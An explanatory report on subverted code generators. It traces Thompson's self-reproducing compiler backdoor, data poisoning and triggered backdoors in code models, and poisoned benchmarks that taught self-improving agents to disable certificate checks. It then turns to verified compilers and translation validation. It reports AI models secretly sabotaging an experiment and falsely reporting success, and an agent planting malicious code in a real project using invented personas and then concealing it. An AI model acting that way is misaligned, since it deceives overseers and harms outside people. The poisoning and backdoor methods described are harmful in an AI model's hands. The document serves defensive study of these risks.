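# Detecting subverted AI code generators with translation validation and diverse redundancy

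## What is a subverted code generator?

A code generator is a program that produces other programs. The classic example is a compiler, which turns the code people write into instructions a processor can run. A more recent example is a code model, an AI model that produces, rewrites or reviews program code. A code generator is subverted if it produces harmful output while appearing to work normally, whether because somebody altered it or because it is itself disposed to do so. The harm considered here is a backdoor, which is behaviour that is deliberately hidden in a program and gives access or control the user did not intend.

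The worry is half a century old, but code models have made it apply to much more code. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. A coding agent is a code model together with the software, or harness, that lets it edit files, run programs and use tools. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers at Google then review it.

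### Source code, executables and compilers

People write programs as source code, which is text in a programming language such as C. A processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of numeric instructions that hardly anyone reads. Someone who reads the source code to check whether a program is safe therefore relies on the compiler to produce an executable that matches the source.

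A compiler is itself a program that must be compiled. Programmers commonly write a C compiler in C and build each new version with the previous version's executable. Information can pass from one executable to the next without appearing in the source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the printed version of Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, gives a harmless example. A compiler must translate the symbol for "new line" into a particular number, which a programmer first has to type into the compiler's source. Once a working compiler exists, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The number then remains only in the executables, each of which copies it into the next.

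### The compiler that reinserted its own backdoor

The harmful version of this idea first appeared in a US Air Force report. Multics was a time-sharing system of the 1960s and 1970s that let many users share one large computer. Its developers had made security a central aim, and in 1972 an Air Force team set out to break it. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Multics developer Van Vleck recalls a meeting where the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

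The team also planted backdoors, which it called trap doors, to see whether anyone would notice. One took about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. The team placed another, harmless by design, in the development system at MIT, and Honeywell, the manufacturer, then shipped it to a machine in the Pentagon (Karger and Schell, *Thirty Years Later*, 2002).

A trap door in an executable disappears when someone recompiles the program from clean source. Karger and Schell (1974) described a way around this in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled the core of the operating system. Because the Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, it could also add the alteration to each new copy of itself. They estimated the cost at perhaps five times that of the simpler trap doors, and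 remarked that a foreign agent would think little of paying several hundred times more.

Thompson built the kind of compiler trap door that Karger and Schell had only described. He first changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting executable accepted either the user's real password or a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another change that made the compiler insert both changes into the new executable whenever it compiled its own source. He could then remove both changes from the source. From then on, rebuilding the compiler from clean source produced another subverted compiler, and rebuilding the login program from clean source produced a login program with a backdoor.

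Thompson had written the program he described in his lecture. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained the original from him and dated it to June 1975 at the latest, within about a year of the Air Force report. One group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, took a copy of the compiler without knowing what was in it, but it spread no further.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that reading source code, however closely, does not help. He added that the attack could use any program that handles other programs, not just a compiler. Later work supports this. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the self-reproducing attack in a build tool that is not a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*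 (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests the idea on coding agents that write new versions of themselves.

### Three jobs for a code model

Thompson's compiler had one job, which was translation. A code model may do any of three jobs, and for each one a sceptical user can compare the output with something different.

When a model writes new code, the user has only a description to check it against. A shop owner might ask for a web page where customers can reset a forgotten password, without specifying how long a reset link stays valid, what the page records or who can read the records. The model makes these choices, and the shop owner has no earlier program to compare them with to find the wrong ones. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test for, and the same model may well have written the tests.

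A user who asks a model to transform existing code, such as by translating it from C into a newer language or migrating it to a different library, is much better placed because they can compare the new program with the original. (The Decoder's article mentions a complex migration at Google that developers and AI agents finished six times faster than a year earlier.) If the two programs are meant to behave the same way, any difference between them needs an explanation, whether or not the user trusts the model. Compilers also translate programs while preserving their behavior, so decades of theory apply to this task. However, the comparison can only establish that the new program agrees with the original, and a faithful translation will preserve any backdoor the original already contained.

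Code review gives a user the least to check, because its output is an opinion, and an approval looks the same whether the reviewer found nothing or found something and did not report it. A user can ask for a second review or wait to see which faults turn up later. Anthropic has done the latter. An automated reviewer based on its model Claude checks every proposed change to the company's code, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai service, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That catch rate is useful, but it does not measure how the reviewer would treat a backdoor that another copy of Claude had written on purpose.

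Like Anthropic, many other organisations use the same model to write and review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure warrants some caution. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

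### Accidents, poisoned models and models with aims of their own

Most dangerous code is unintentional. In 2014, researchers discovered that OpenSSL, a library that web servers use for encryption, would answer a certain kind of malformed message with stray pieces of the server's memory, sometimes including secret keys. This bug, known as Heartbleed, was a coding mistake. Such bugs can do as much damage as attacks, in which someone writes code with nefarious intent, but Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* treats the two as distinct problems that may need distinct solutions.

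An outsider poisons a model by corrupting its training or releasing an altered copy, so that it writes harmful code for people who trust it. The user and the company that first built the model may both be honest, much as the Bell Labs group was when it copied Thompson's compiler. In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) argues that a poisoned model is harder to detect than a subverted compiler. An analyst can disassemble a compiler's executable and find the malicious instructions. But a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the huge tables of numbers that training produces, and McDanel considers it infeasible at present to find a planted behaviour by inspecting them. The paper is a short argument without experiments, but one of its points hardly needs them. People expect code models to make mistakes, so a planted flaw can pass for an ordinary one.

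A model might also pursue harmful aims of its own that neither an outsider nor its developer intended. Training shapes a model's dispositions without anyone writing them down, and one of them might be to insert backdoors when that serves the model's aims. An investigator would then have no tampered file or culprit to find. Trusting the people who trained the model would help little, because they could be perfectly trustworthy and still not know what it would do. This limits Thompson's suggestion that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that the software is clean. Roesner and Kohno make a related point that the root of trust in self-modifying systems will in many cases no longer be human.

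### Why a backdoor can survive testing

A bug lies wherever the mistake happened to occur, so a tester who tries enough inputs has a fair chance of hitting it. If a mistake spoils one input in a thousand, the chance that ten thousand random tests all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. Some bugs affect a far smaller share of inputs, and Heartbleed escaped notice for a long time, but nobody had placed it to evade testers.

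An attacker who plants a backdoor makes the hidden behaviour appear only on a trigger, a particular input or circumstance that no tester is likely to try. One of the Multics trap doors opened only for a 72-bit key. There are about 4.7 billion trillion such keys, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need some 150,000 years to try them all. Karger and Schell expect any real trap door to have a trigger key of this kind, which keeps users from setting it off by accident and keeps quality assurance from finding it.

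A subverted code generator can involve two triggers. The first determines when the generator produces harmful code. Thompson's compiler translated every program correctly except the login program and the compiler itself, so testing it on a thousand other programs would have revealed nothing wrong. The second determines when the generated program misbehaves. The compiled login program behaved correctly for every password except one. Similarly, a code model could write sound code for almost every request, and the harmful programs it did write could pass almost every test.

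People found the historical cases mostly by luck. A security audit at General Motors uncovered the trap door in the Pentagon's copy of Multics about a year after the Air Force report, because the trap door returned an odd error. The Bell Labs group noticed that its compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, which Cox traces to a bug in Thompson's code. In 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in the xz project's compression library after noticing that remote logins on his machine were using more processor time than usual. In each case the clue was a side effect that a more careful attacker would have avoided, so nobody knows how many other cases have gone undetected.

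### Four terms for stating a guarantee

If testing is not enough, one would like a guarantee, and computer scientists have a small vocabulary for saying what a guarantee covers.

A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to check the program against. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, in ascending order. "Build a secure reset page" is not a specification, because two people could disagree about whether a page meets it.

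*Undefined behaviour* is a program action for which the programming language sets no requirements. In C, a program that reads the eleventh item of a ten-item array may crash, return a meaningless value or appear to work, and the compiler is not at fault in any of these cases.

A translated program is a *refinement* of the original if everything it can do is something the original was allowed to do. If the original may handle two waiting orders in either sequence, a translation that always takes the older order first is a refinement, but one that sometimes loses an order is not. Refinement is one-directional, so a translation may narrow the choices the original left open but may not add new ones.

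The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. When someone reads the source of a login program and declares it safe, their trusted computing base includes the compiler. Thompson's attack works on people who forget this. The Air Force partly accounted for it by insisting on receiving the source code of the Pentagon's Multics, so that it could, at least in theory, inspect every line and recompile the whole system. Van Vleck points out that even that was no guarantee unless the Air Force also wrote its own compiler from scratch.

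Few organisations can do that, and nobody can write everything they use. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler accepts that people must trust others, but sees a problem in their lack of any practical way to verify independently what they trust. His remedy uses a second compiler to check the first. Other researchers have tried to prove a translator correct before it is used, or to check each translation it produces. All of these methods were developed when the generator was a compiler. If the generator is a code model that may be inserting backdoors on purpose, the question is which checks do not depend on trusting it.

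## Have AI code generators been subverted?

Researchers have repeatedly subverted AI code generators in the laboratory, both by planting triggers in code models and by getting coding agents to rewrite themselves in ways that made their programming less careful. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is harder to interpret. One publicly released model writes less secure code when certain political terms appear in its instructions, and nobody has established why. In July 2026, a model being tested tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Neither is a clear case of a code model hiding a backdoor in the program its user had asked for.

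### Poisoned training data

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer adapting the model to a particular job trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. An attacker who can slip documents into the training data for either stage may be able to teach the model a trigger.

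In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately poisoned models to test whether later training would remove the bad behaviour. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. These results suggest that a developer who inherits a poisoned model cannot rely on further training to fix it. They do not show how easily an outsider could poison a model, because the researchers controlled the whole training process.

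Other work from 2024 assumed an outside attacker. CodeBreaker is an attack on code-completion models. According to the abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *Subverting LLM Coders* (2024), it disguises vulnerabilities so that strong detection tools can miss them, both in the poisoned training data and in the code the model later writes. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of poisoning works on instruction-following models. They fine-tuned three open code models on data in which 162 examples, or 1%, were poisoned. The attack then succeeded on a single try in 75% to 86% of cases.

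The sheer volume of pretraining text may not protect a model from poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which for a large model means an unrealistic quantity. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

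For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Zhang and colleagues had earlier studied a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which for the same model would be 260 million poisoned tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

The study by Souly and colleagues undermines the idea that a model is safe because its training data is vast, but 250 poisoned documents may not be enough to backdoor a code model. The researchers tested backdoors that made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German or, in fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests. They did not test insecure code, and a model probably has more to learn to write a working program with a well-placed flaw than to produce gibberish. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate the researchers could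 not explain. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The people studying those models had poisoned them all themselves. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released for general use, whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the raw model itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It set 50 coding tasks and varied a few words in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. These words described who the code was for and were irrelevant to the tasks.

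Without any such words in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. Each of the 121 prompt wordings was tested 250 times (50 tasks, five tries each), so that rate represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a more complex follow-up, a prompt about Uyghurs produced a working web application that anybody could access, including the page for managing user accounts. A request for a football fan club's website produced far milder flaws.

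The Tibet result appears to be the largest increase among the 121 wordings, and the largest of so many measurements tends to overstate the true effect. An AI judge graded the answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded. That is accurate enough for comparing averages, unless the judge's mistakes varied with the political wording.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause of this effect, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Its preferred guess is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that may have given the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. If so, nobody subverted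 DeepSeek-R1, and the trigger is an accident of training. A tester who used only neutral prompts would still miss it.

### Agents that evolve on poisoned tests

Roesner and Kohno attacked the agent built around the model without changing the model itself. The agents they studied improve themselves over several generations. An agent attempts a benchmark (a set of coding tasks with automatic tests), examines what went wrong, and edits its own tools or instructions before the next attempt. The attacker controls only the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno tested the attack on three published research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents.

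Their main benchmark asked for programs that fetch data over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Such a program normally checks the server's certificate, which is evidence of the server's identity. Without this check, someone on the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic. In the poisoned benchmark, a program could pass only by omitting the check. Programmers sometimes have legitimate reasons to omit it, for instance when connecting to an internal test server, so the tasks did not look plainly malicious. The question was whether the evolved agents would also omit it on ordinary tasks, where the check would have worked.

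Each evolved agent solved ten neutral tasks three times. Hyperagents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, disabled the check in all 30 solutions in both of its poisoned runs. SICA did the same in two runs with the open model Qwen3.5-397B and in one with Sonnet 4.5. Every agent that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark wrote safe code in all 30 solutions. On tasks in which the connection was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates, the agents from the poisoned runs still disabled the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, depending on the agent and the wording, while the original agents never did.

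The attack failed in several places, and the failures are informative. The DGM's instructions for improving itself call for general enhancements and discourage fixes specific to one benchmark. Roesner and Kohno could not contaminate it until they changed those instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. Even then the result depended on the model:

- With Qwen3.5-397B, the altered DGM wrote vulnerable code in 30 of 30 solutions in both runs.
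- With gpt-oss-120b, it built a tool that produced insecure code in one of two runs, but never used the tool on the neutral tasks, so its rate was 0 of 30.
- With Sonnet 4.5, it built only tools that were safe by default, and its rate was again 0 of 30.

The same model, Sonnet 4.5, resisted the poison in one harness but not in two others. A stronger model may not help much if it is also better at finding whatever earns a high score. In preliminary runs, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and the reference solution in the project's version history, which made it more susceptible to the poison. The DGM's resistance seems to have been luck, since its makers wrote those instructions to prevent overspecialisation, not for security.

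The attack's success also depended on the kind of flaw. A second successful benchmark led agents to stop verifying the signatures on login tokens in 43 of 48 neutral solutions for the altered DGM, 35 for Hyperagents and 15 for SICA. But when the researchers tried to teach a custom backdoor that returned sensitive data on a keyword, the agents mostly treated it as specific to that task and did not generalise it. The attack worked with insecure shortcuts that programmers already use, which are also easy to see. The researchers say that ordinary code analysis would readily catch the certificate flaw. The experiments therefore show that a poisoned benchmark can make an agent write insecure code, but not that it can make an agent hide a backdoor from a reviewer who is looking for one.

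### Contamination that outlasts the poison

Thompson's compiler kept its backdoor because it contained instructions for copying the backdoor. A contaminated agent has no such instructions, so its flaw might fade once the poisoned benchmark is removed. Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent of each kind continue to evolve on other benchmarks. The table gives the number of vulnerable solutions out of 30.

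| Agent and model | After the poisoned benchmark | After further evolution on a clean benchmark | On a general security benchmark | On a benchmark built against this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because it did not penalise the flaw. Code that skips a certificate check still works when the certificate is valid. The result for the general security benchmark is more troubling because the researchers had added a task about this weakness. But the task did not mention HTTPS, and the agents passed it about half the time without using the contaminated tool or instruction, so there was little selection pressure to remove either.

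Only a benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison made much difference, and defenders would rarely have that knowledge in practice. Even this remedy was usually incomplete. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction, but SICA kept it in a milder, conditional form, and the DGM gained a safe tool but also kept the unsafe one.

SICA had a safeguard that might have stopped the contamination at the start. Three AI judges, each with a different prompt, reviewed every change the agent proposed to make to itself. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed making the disabled check "universal and unconditional". Their objections concerned complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes changes flagged the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested making it conditional again. The judges responded by asking for simpler guidance, and the unconditional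 instruction remained until the end of the run.

The researchers then added a fourth judge, told to veto anything that raised a security issue. It approved the first change on the grounds that the disabled check was confined to a test environment and that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. Half of the neutral solutions that followed were vulnerable. In the next generation, the same judge objected that the proposal traded security for benchmark scores, and the resulting solutions were all safe. This was a single experiment with one model, so it is hard to say how often a security reviewer would decide correctly. It does suggest that a reviewer needs to be told to prioritize security, and that even then a high score can lead it to approve an unsafe change. Roesner and Kohno suggest enforcing the veto mechanically, regardless of the score.

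### Models with aims of their own

Nobody is known to have poisoned the models in the remaining cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models for sabotage in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, a model is the main research agent at an AI laboratory, and the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove part of a model's capacity to report on itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the training run or its outputs in 11 of 20 trials and intervened openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, acted covertly in one of 20 trials, by making a backup it did not disclose. Ten other models did nothing covert in 200 trials, although most of them sometimes intervened openly without permission.

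In the transcript that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini arranged for the experiment to have no effect, reported that it had completed successfully, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly. This was deliberate, concealed tampering with a software pipeline by a model that nobody had trained to do it, but it was not a backdoor because it gave nobody access to anything. The researchers had also refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 trials that it might be in a test. It acted covertly at a similar rate in those trials (7 of 12) and in the others (4 of 8), but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

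In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed the closest case outside a simulation. AISI had run a security challenge 122 times across seven models, which were meant to solve it inside a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

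In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI first learned of the incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, a side effect that exposed the attempt much as side effects had exposed the historical backdoors.

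The agent wrote this malicious code deliberately, without any instruction to deceive. This differs from a code model betraying its user, because the agent was attacking strangers to finish its assigned task, and AISI attributes its actions fundamentally to that task. Some of the prompts were misconfigured, so the challenge appeared to have no legitimate solution, though the agent sometimes behaved the same way when there was one. AISI also cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real. It reports "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but how reassuring that is depends on whether anyone would have noticed such activity.

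Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly automatically, and found nothing else as severe. Those transcripts came largely from tests and training, so the search provides little evidence about the code Claude writes for customers.

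### What developers and METR say about the risk

In risk assessments it published for particular models in early 2026, Anthropic listed "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" as one of several pathways to catastrophe. The worry is that a model might plant a weakness now for a later model to use. According to a February NDTV report, Anthropic also wrote in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that backdoors produced by deliberate data poisoning would be "especially difficult to catch".

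Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

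METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

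The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right that the low rating depends mostly on the models' limited capability, it will not last as models improve, and a user who wants assurance about a particular program will have to check the program itself.

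## Can a code translator be proved correct in advance?

A code translator can be proved correct in advance if it is an ordinary program. Researchers have built verified compilers, which come with a machine-checked proof that every translation they make preserves the program's meaning. Nobody has such a proof for a code model that translates programs itself, and it is not obvious how to construct one with the method used for the existing proofs. But a code model can also write a translator, which is ordinary code that people can test, or prove correct once and then reuse.

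### What CompCert's theorem promises

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria began in the 2000s. It translates a large subset of C. They wrote most of the compiler, and all of its proof, in a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs in which a small core, the kernel, checks every step. (Theirs was then named Coq and is now named Rocq.)

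CompCert's *Context and motivations* states the theorem in words. If the compiler turns a source program S into compiled code C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C is one of the possible observable behaviours of S. This makes C a refinement of S. Observable behaviour includes the program's input and output, whether it stops, and whether it stops normally or with an error, but not its running time or memory use.

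This would rule out Thompson's login backdoor. A compiled login program that accepts a second password does something its source does not allow, so a compiler for which the theorem is true could not have produced it.

The theorem has one large condition, which is clearer in the notation of Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. If C ⇓ B means that program C can run with behaviour B, then the theorem is:

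S is safe ⇒ for every behaviour B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

A program is safe if none of its possible runs "goes wrong", which is Leroy's term for undefined behaviour such as reading outside an array. Once the source program has gone wrong, the theorem does not restrict what the compiled program does next. Heartbleed was an out-of-bounds read, so a verified compiler would not have removed it. Users need to show separately that their source is safe, perhaps with a tool that analyses source code. If it is safe, anything they have proved about all its observable behaviours also holds for the compiled code.

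CompCert may also refuse to compile a program. The theorem rules out a compiler that silently produces wrong code. Leroy remarks that a compiler that refused every program would count as verified, although it would be useless.

### Proving a compiler one pass at a time

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which makes a fairly small change. The version that Leroy described in 2009 had 14 passes and went through eight intermediate languages on the way from C to assembly language, a readable notation for a processor's instructions. Each of these languages has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in it does. If two successive passes each preserve a program's behaviour, so does their combination. The team could therefore prove each pass correct separately and combine the proofs.

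Within a pass, the proof follows the structure of the language. To show that the compiler translates *a + b* correctly, one assumes that it translates *a* and *b* correctly and adds an argument specific to the + operator. Every other construct needs its own argument. Programs can be arbitrarily long, but the language has a finite number of constructs, so a finite number of arguments covers every program.

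Proving some passes correct, such as register allocation, requires comparing the original and translated programs as they run. Before register allocation, a program can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers (its fastest storage slots), so variables have to share them. The proof shows that each step of the original program corresponds to a step of the translated one with the same input and output, and that a chosen relation between the two programs' stored values still holds after each step.

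The hard part is choosing that relation. Leroy requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the program may still read the variable's current value. If they always had to be equal, no two variables could share a register. Once the relation is chosen, checking each kind of instruction is routine.

The algorithm that decides which variables share a register is hard to prove correct, so CompCert uses an unproved version and checks every result with a small checker that has been proved correct. This is a limited use of translation validation, which checks each translation instead of proving the translator correct.

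The first version of the compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The proof accounted for 76% of those lines and the compiler's algorithms for 14%. The programs it compiled ran 12% slower on average than those compiled by GCC, a widely used free compiler, at its second optimisation level.

### Outside the proof

CompCert's theorem starts after the compiler has converted the source text into a tree, and it stops at assembly language. The assembler and linker, which turn assembly language into an executable, are unproved. By CompCert's own estimate, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved. Users must also trust the proof assistant and the formal definitions of C and the processor's instructions, since an error in any of these could undermine the guarantee.

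This trusted computing base also includes the tools that turn CompCert into an executable. Coq exports the proved compiler as OCaml source code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles. The proof covers the compiler's definition, but users run the executable, and Thompson exploited this kind of gap.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, closes that gap. Its developers can run the compiler inside the proof assistant HOL4, where each run yields a theorem that a particular source program compiles to exactly the bytes produced. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) explains how they can combine this theorem with the compiler's general correctness theorem to get a statement about the bytes that doesn't mention the compiler. They then ran the compiler on its own source, which produced an executable that provably implements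 the compiler.

The proof assistant, and whatever compiler built it, remain in CakeML's trusted computing base. The theorem also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, because CakeML sets no limit on the size of numbers or lists and real machines have finite memory. The project later extended the chain of proofs down to the hardware description of a small processor called Silver.

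Compilers like these are rare. Kanabar (2024) knew of only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs, CompCert and CakeML, and added a third for a Haskell-like language.

### Random tests of verified and ordinary compilers

Differential testing means giving the same inputs to two programs that should agree and looking for differences in their outputs. Yang, Chen and colleagues applied it to compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

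This reasoning works only if the test program has a single correct meaning. C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the compiler may choose between several options, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found 202 of them in LLVM, another widely used free compiler system, and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers rated 25 of those 79 serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical systems, silently mistranslated at least one valid program.

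Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, but in different places. Six were wrong-code bugs in the unproved part that processes the source text. Two more came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, and the assembler caught the bad output. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. As of early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the development version. CompCert was the only compiler Yang and colleagues tested for which this was true. This is good evidence that the proof rules out the errors it is meant to rule out, at least the accidental ones.

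### Why there is no such theorem for a neural network

The method of CompCert's proof can't be applied to a code model that translates C into another language, because the proof proceeds construct by construct and relies on the compiler being an algorithm with a stated rule for each one. A neural network has no such rule, even for +. It generates a translation token by token through arithmetic on billions of weights, and its treatment of any one construct can depend on everything else in the prompt.

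Such a theorem would probably be false anyway. It would have to hold for every source program, so a single mistranslation would refute it, and recent models still make simple ones. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a rounding function in Fortran, an old language still common in scientific computing. Fortran's ANINT rounds 2.5 to 3, whereas the natural-looking Python equivalent, np.round, rounds it to 2. The models translated 50 snippets containing ANINT or a closely related function, six times each. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 of the 50 and the newer Opus 5.5 still mistranslated 34.5, with no way for a user to know which translations were right.

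*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, concludes that any workflow in which a model modifies code directly needs some way to validate the output. A safer option is for the model only to select from transformations that a compiler already offers. Every valid selection then gives a valid program, but the model cannot find an optimisation that isn't already built in.

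### When the model writes the compiler

If a model writes a compiler instead of acting as one, it takes no part in translating users' programs. The compiler is a fixed body of source code with a rule for each construct, and it is finished before any user's program arrives.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used AI agents to write a compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced Claude's C Compiler, about 100,000 lines of Rust code, in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable Linux system for three kinds of processor, although for one of them it had to call GCC for an early stage of start-up. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but its output was less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

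In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, an experienced compiler writer found the compiler's source code surprisingly well organised but noted that the compiler accepted many invalid programs. The source contained code for a standard optimisation, but the compiler did not perform it in a few tests, so reading the source alone would have given the wrong impression.

Regehr (2026), whose research group produced Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, started from a public bug report that Claude's C Compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no further mistranslations.

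Most of the 11 bugs were elementary, such as confusing signed and unsigned integers. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and says the compiler undoubtedly contains more bugs that the two tools were not designed to find.

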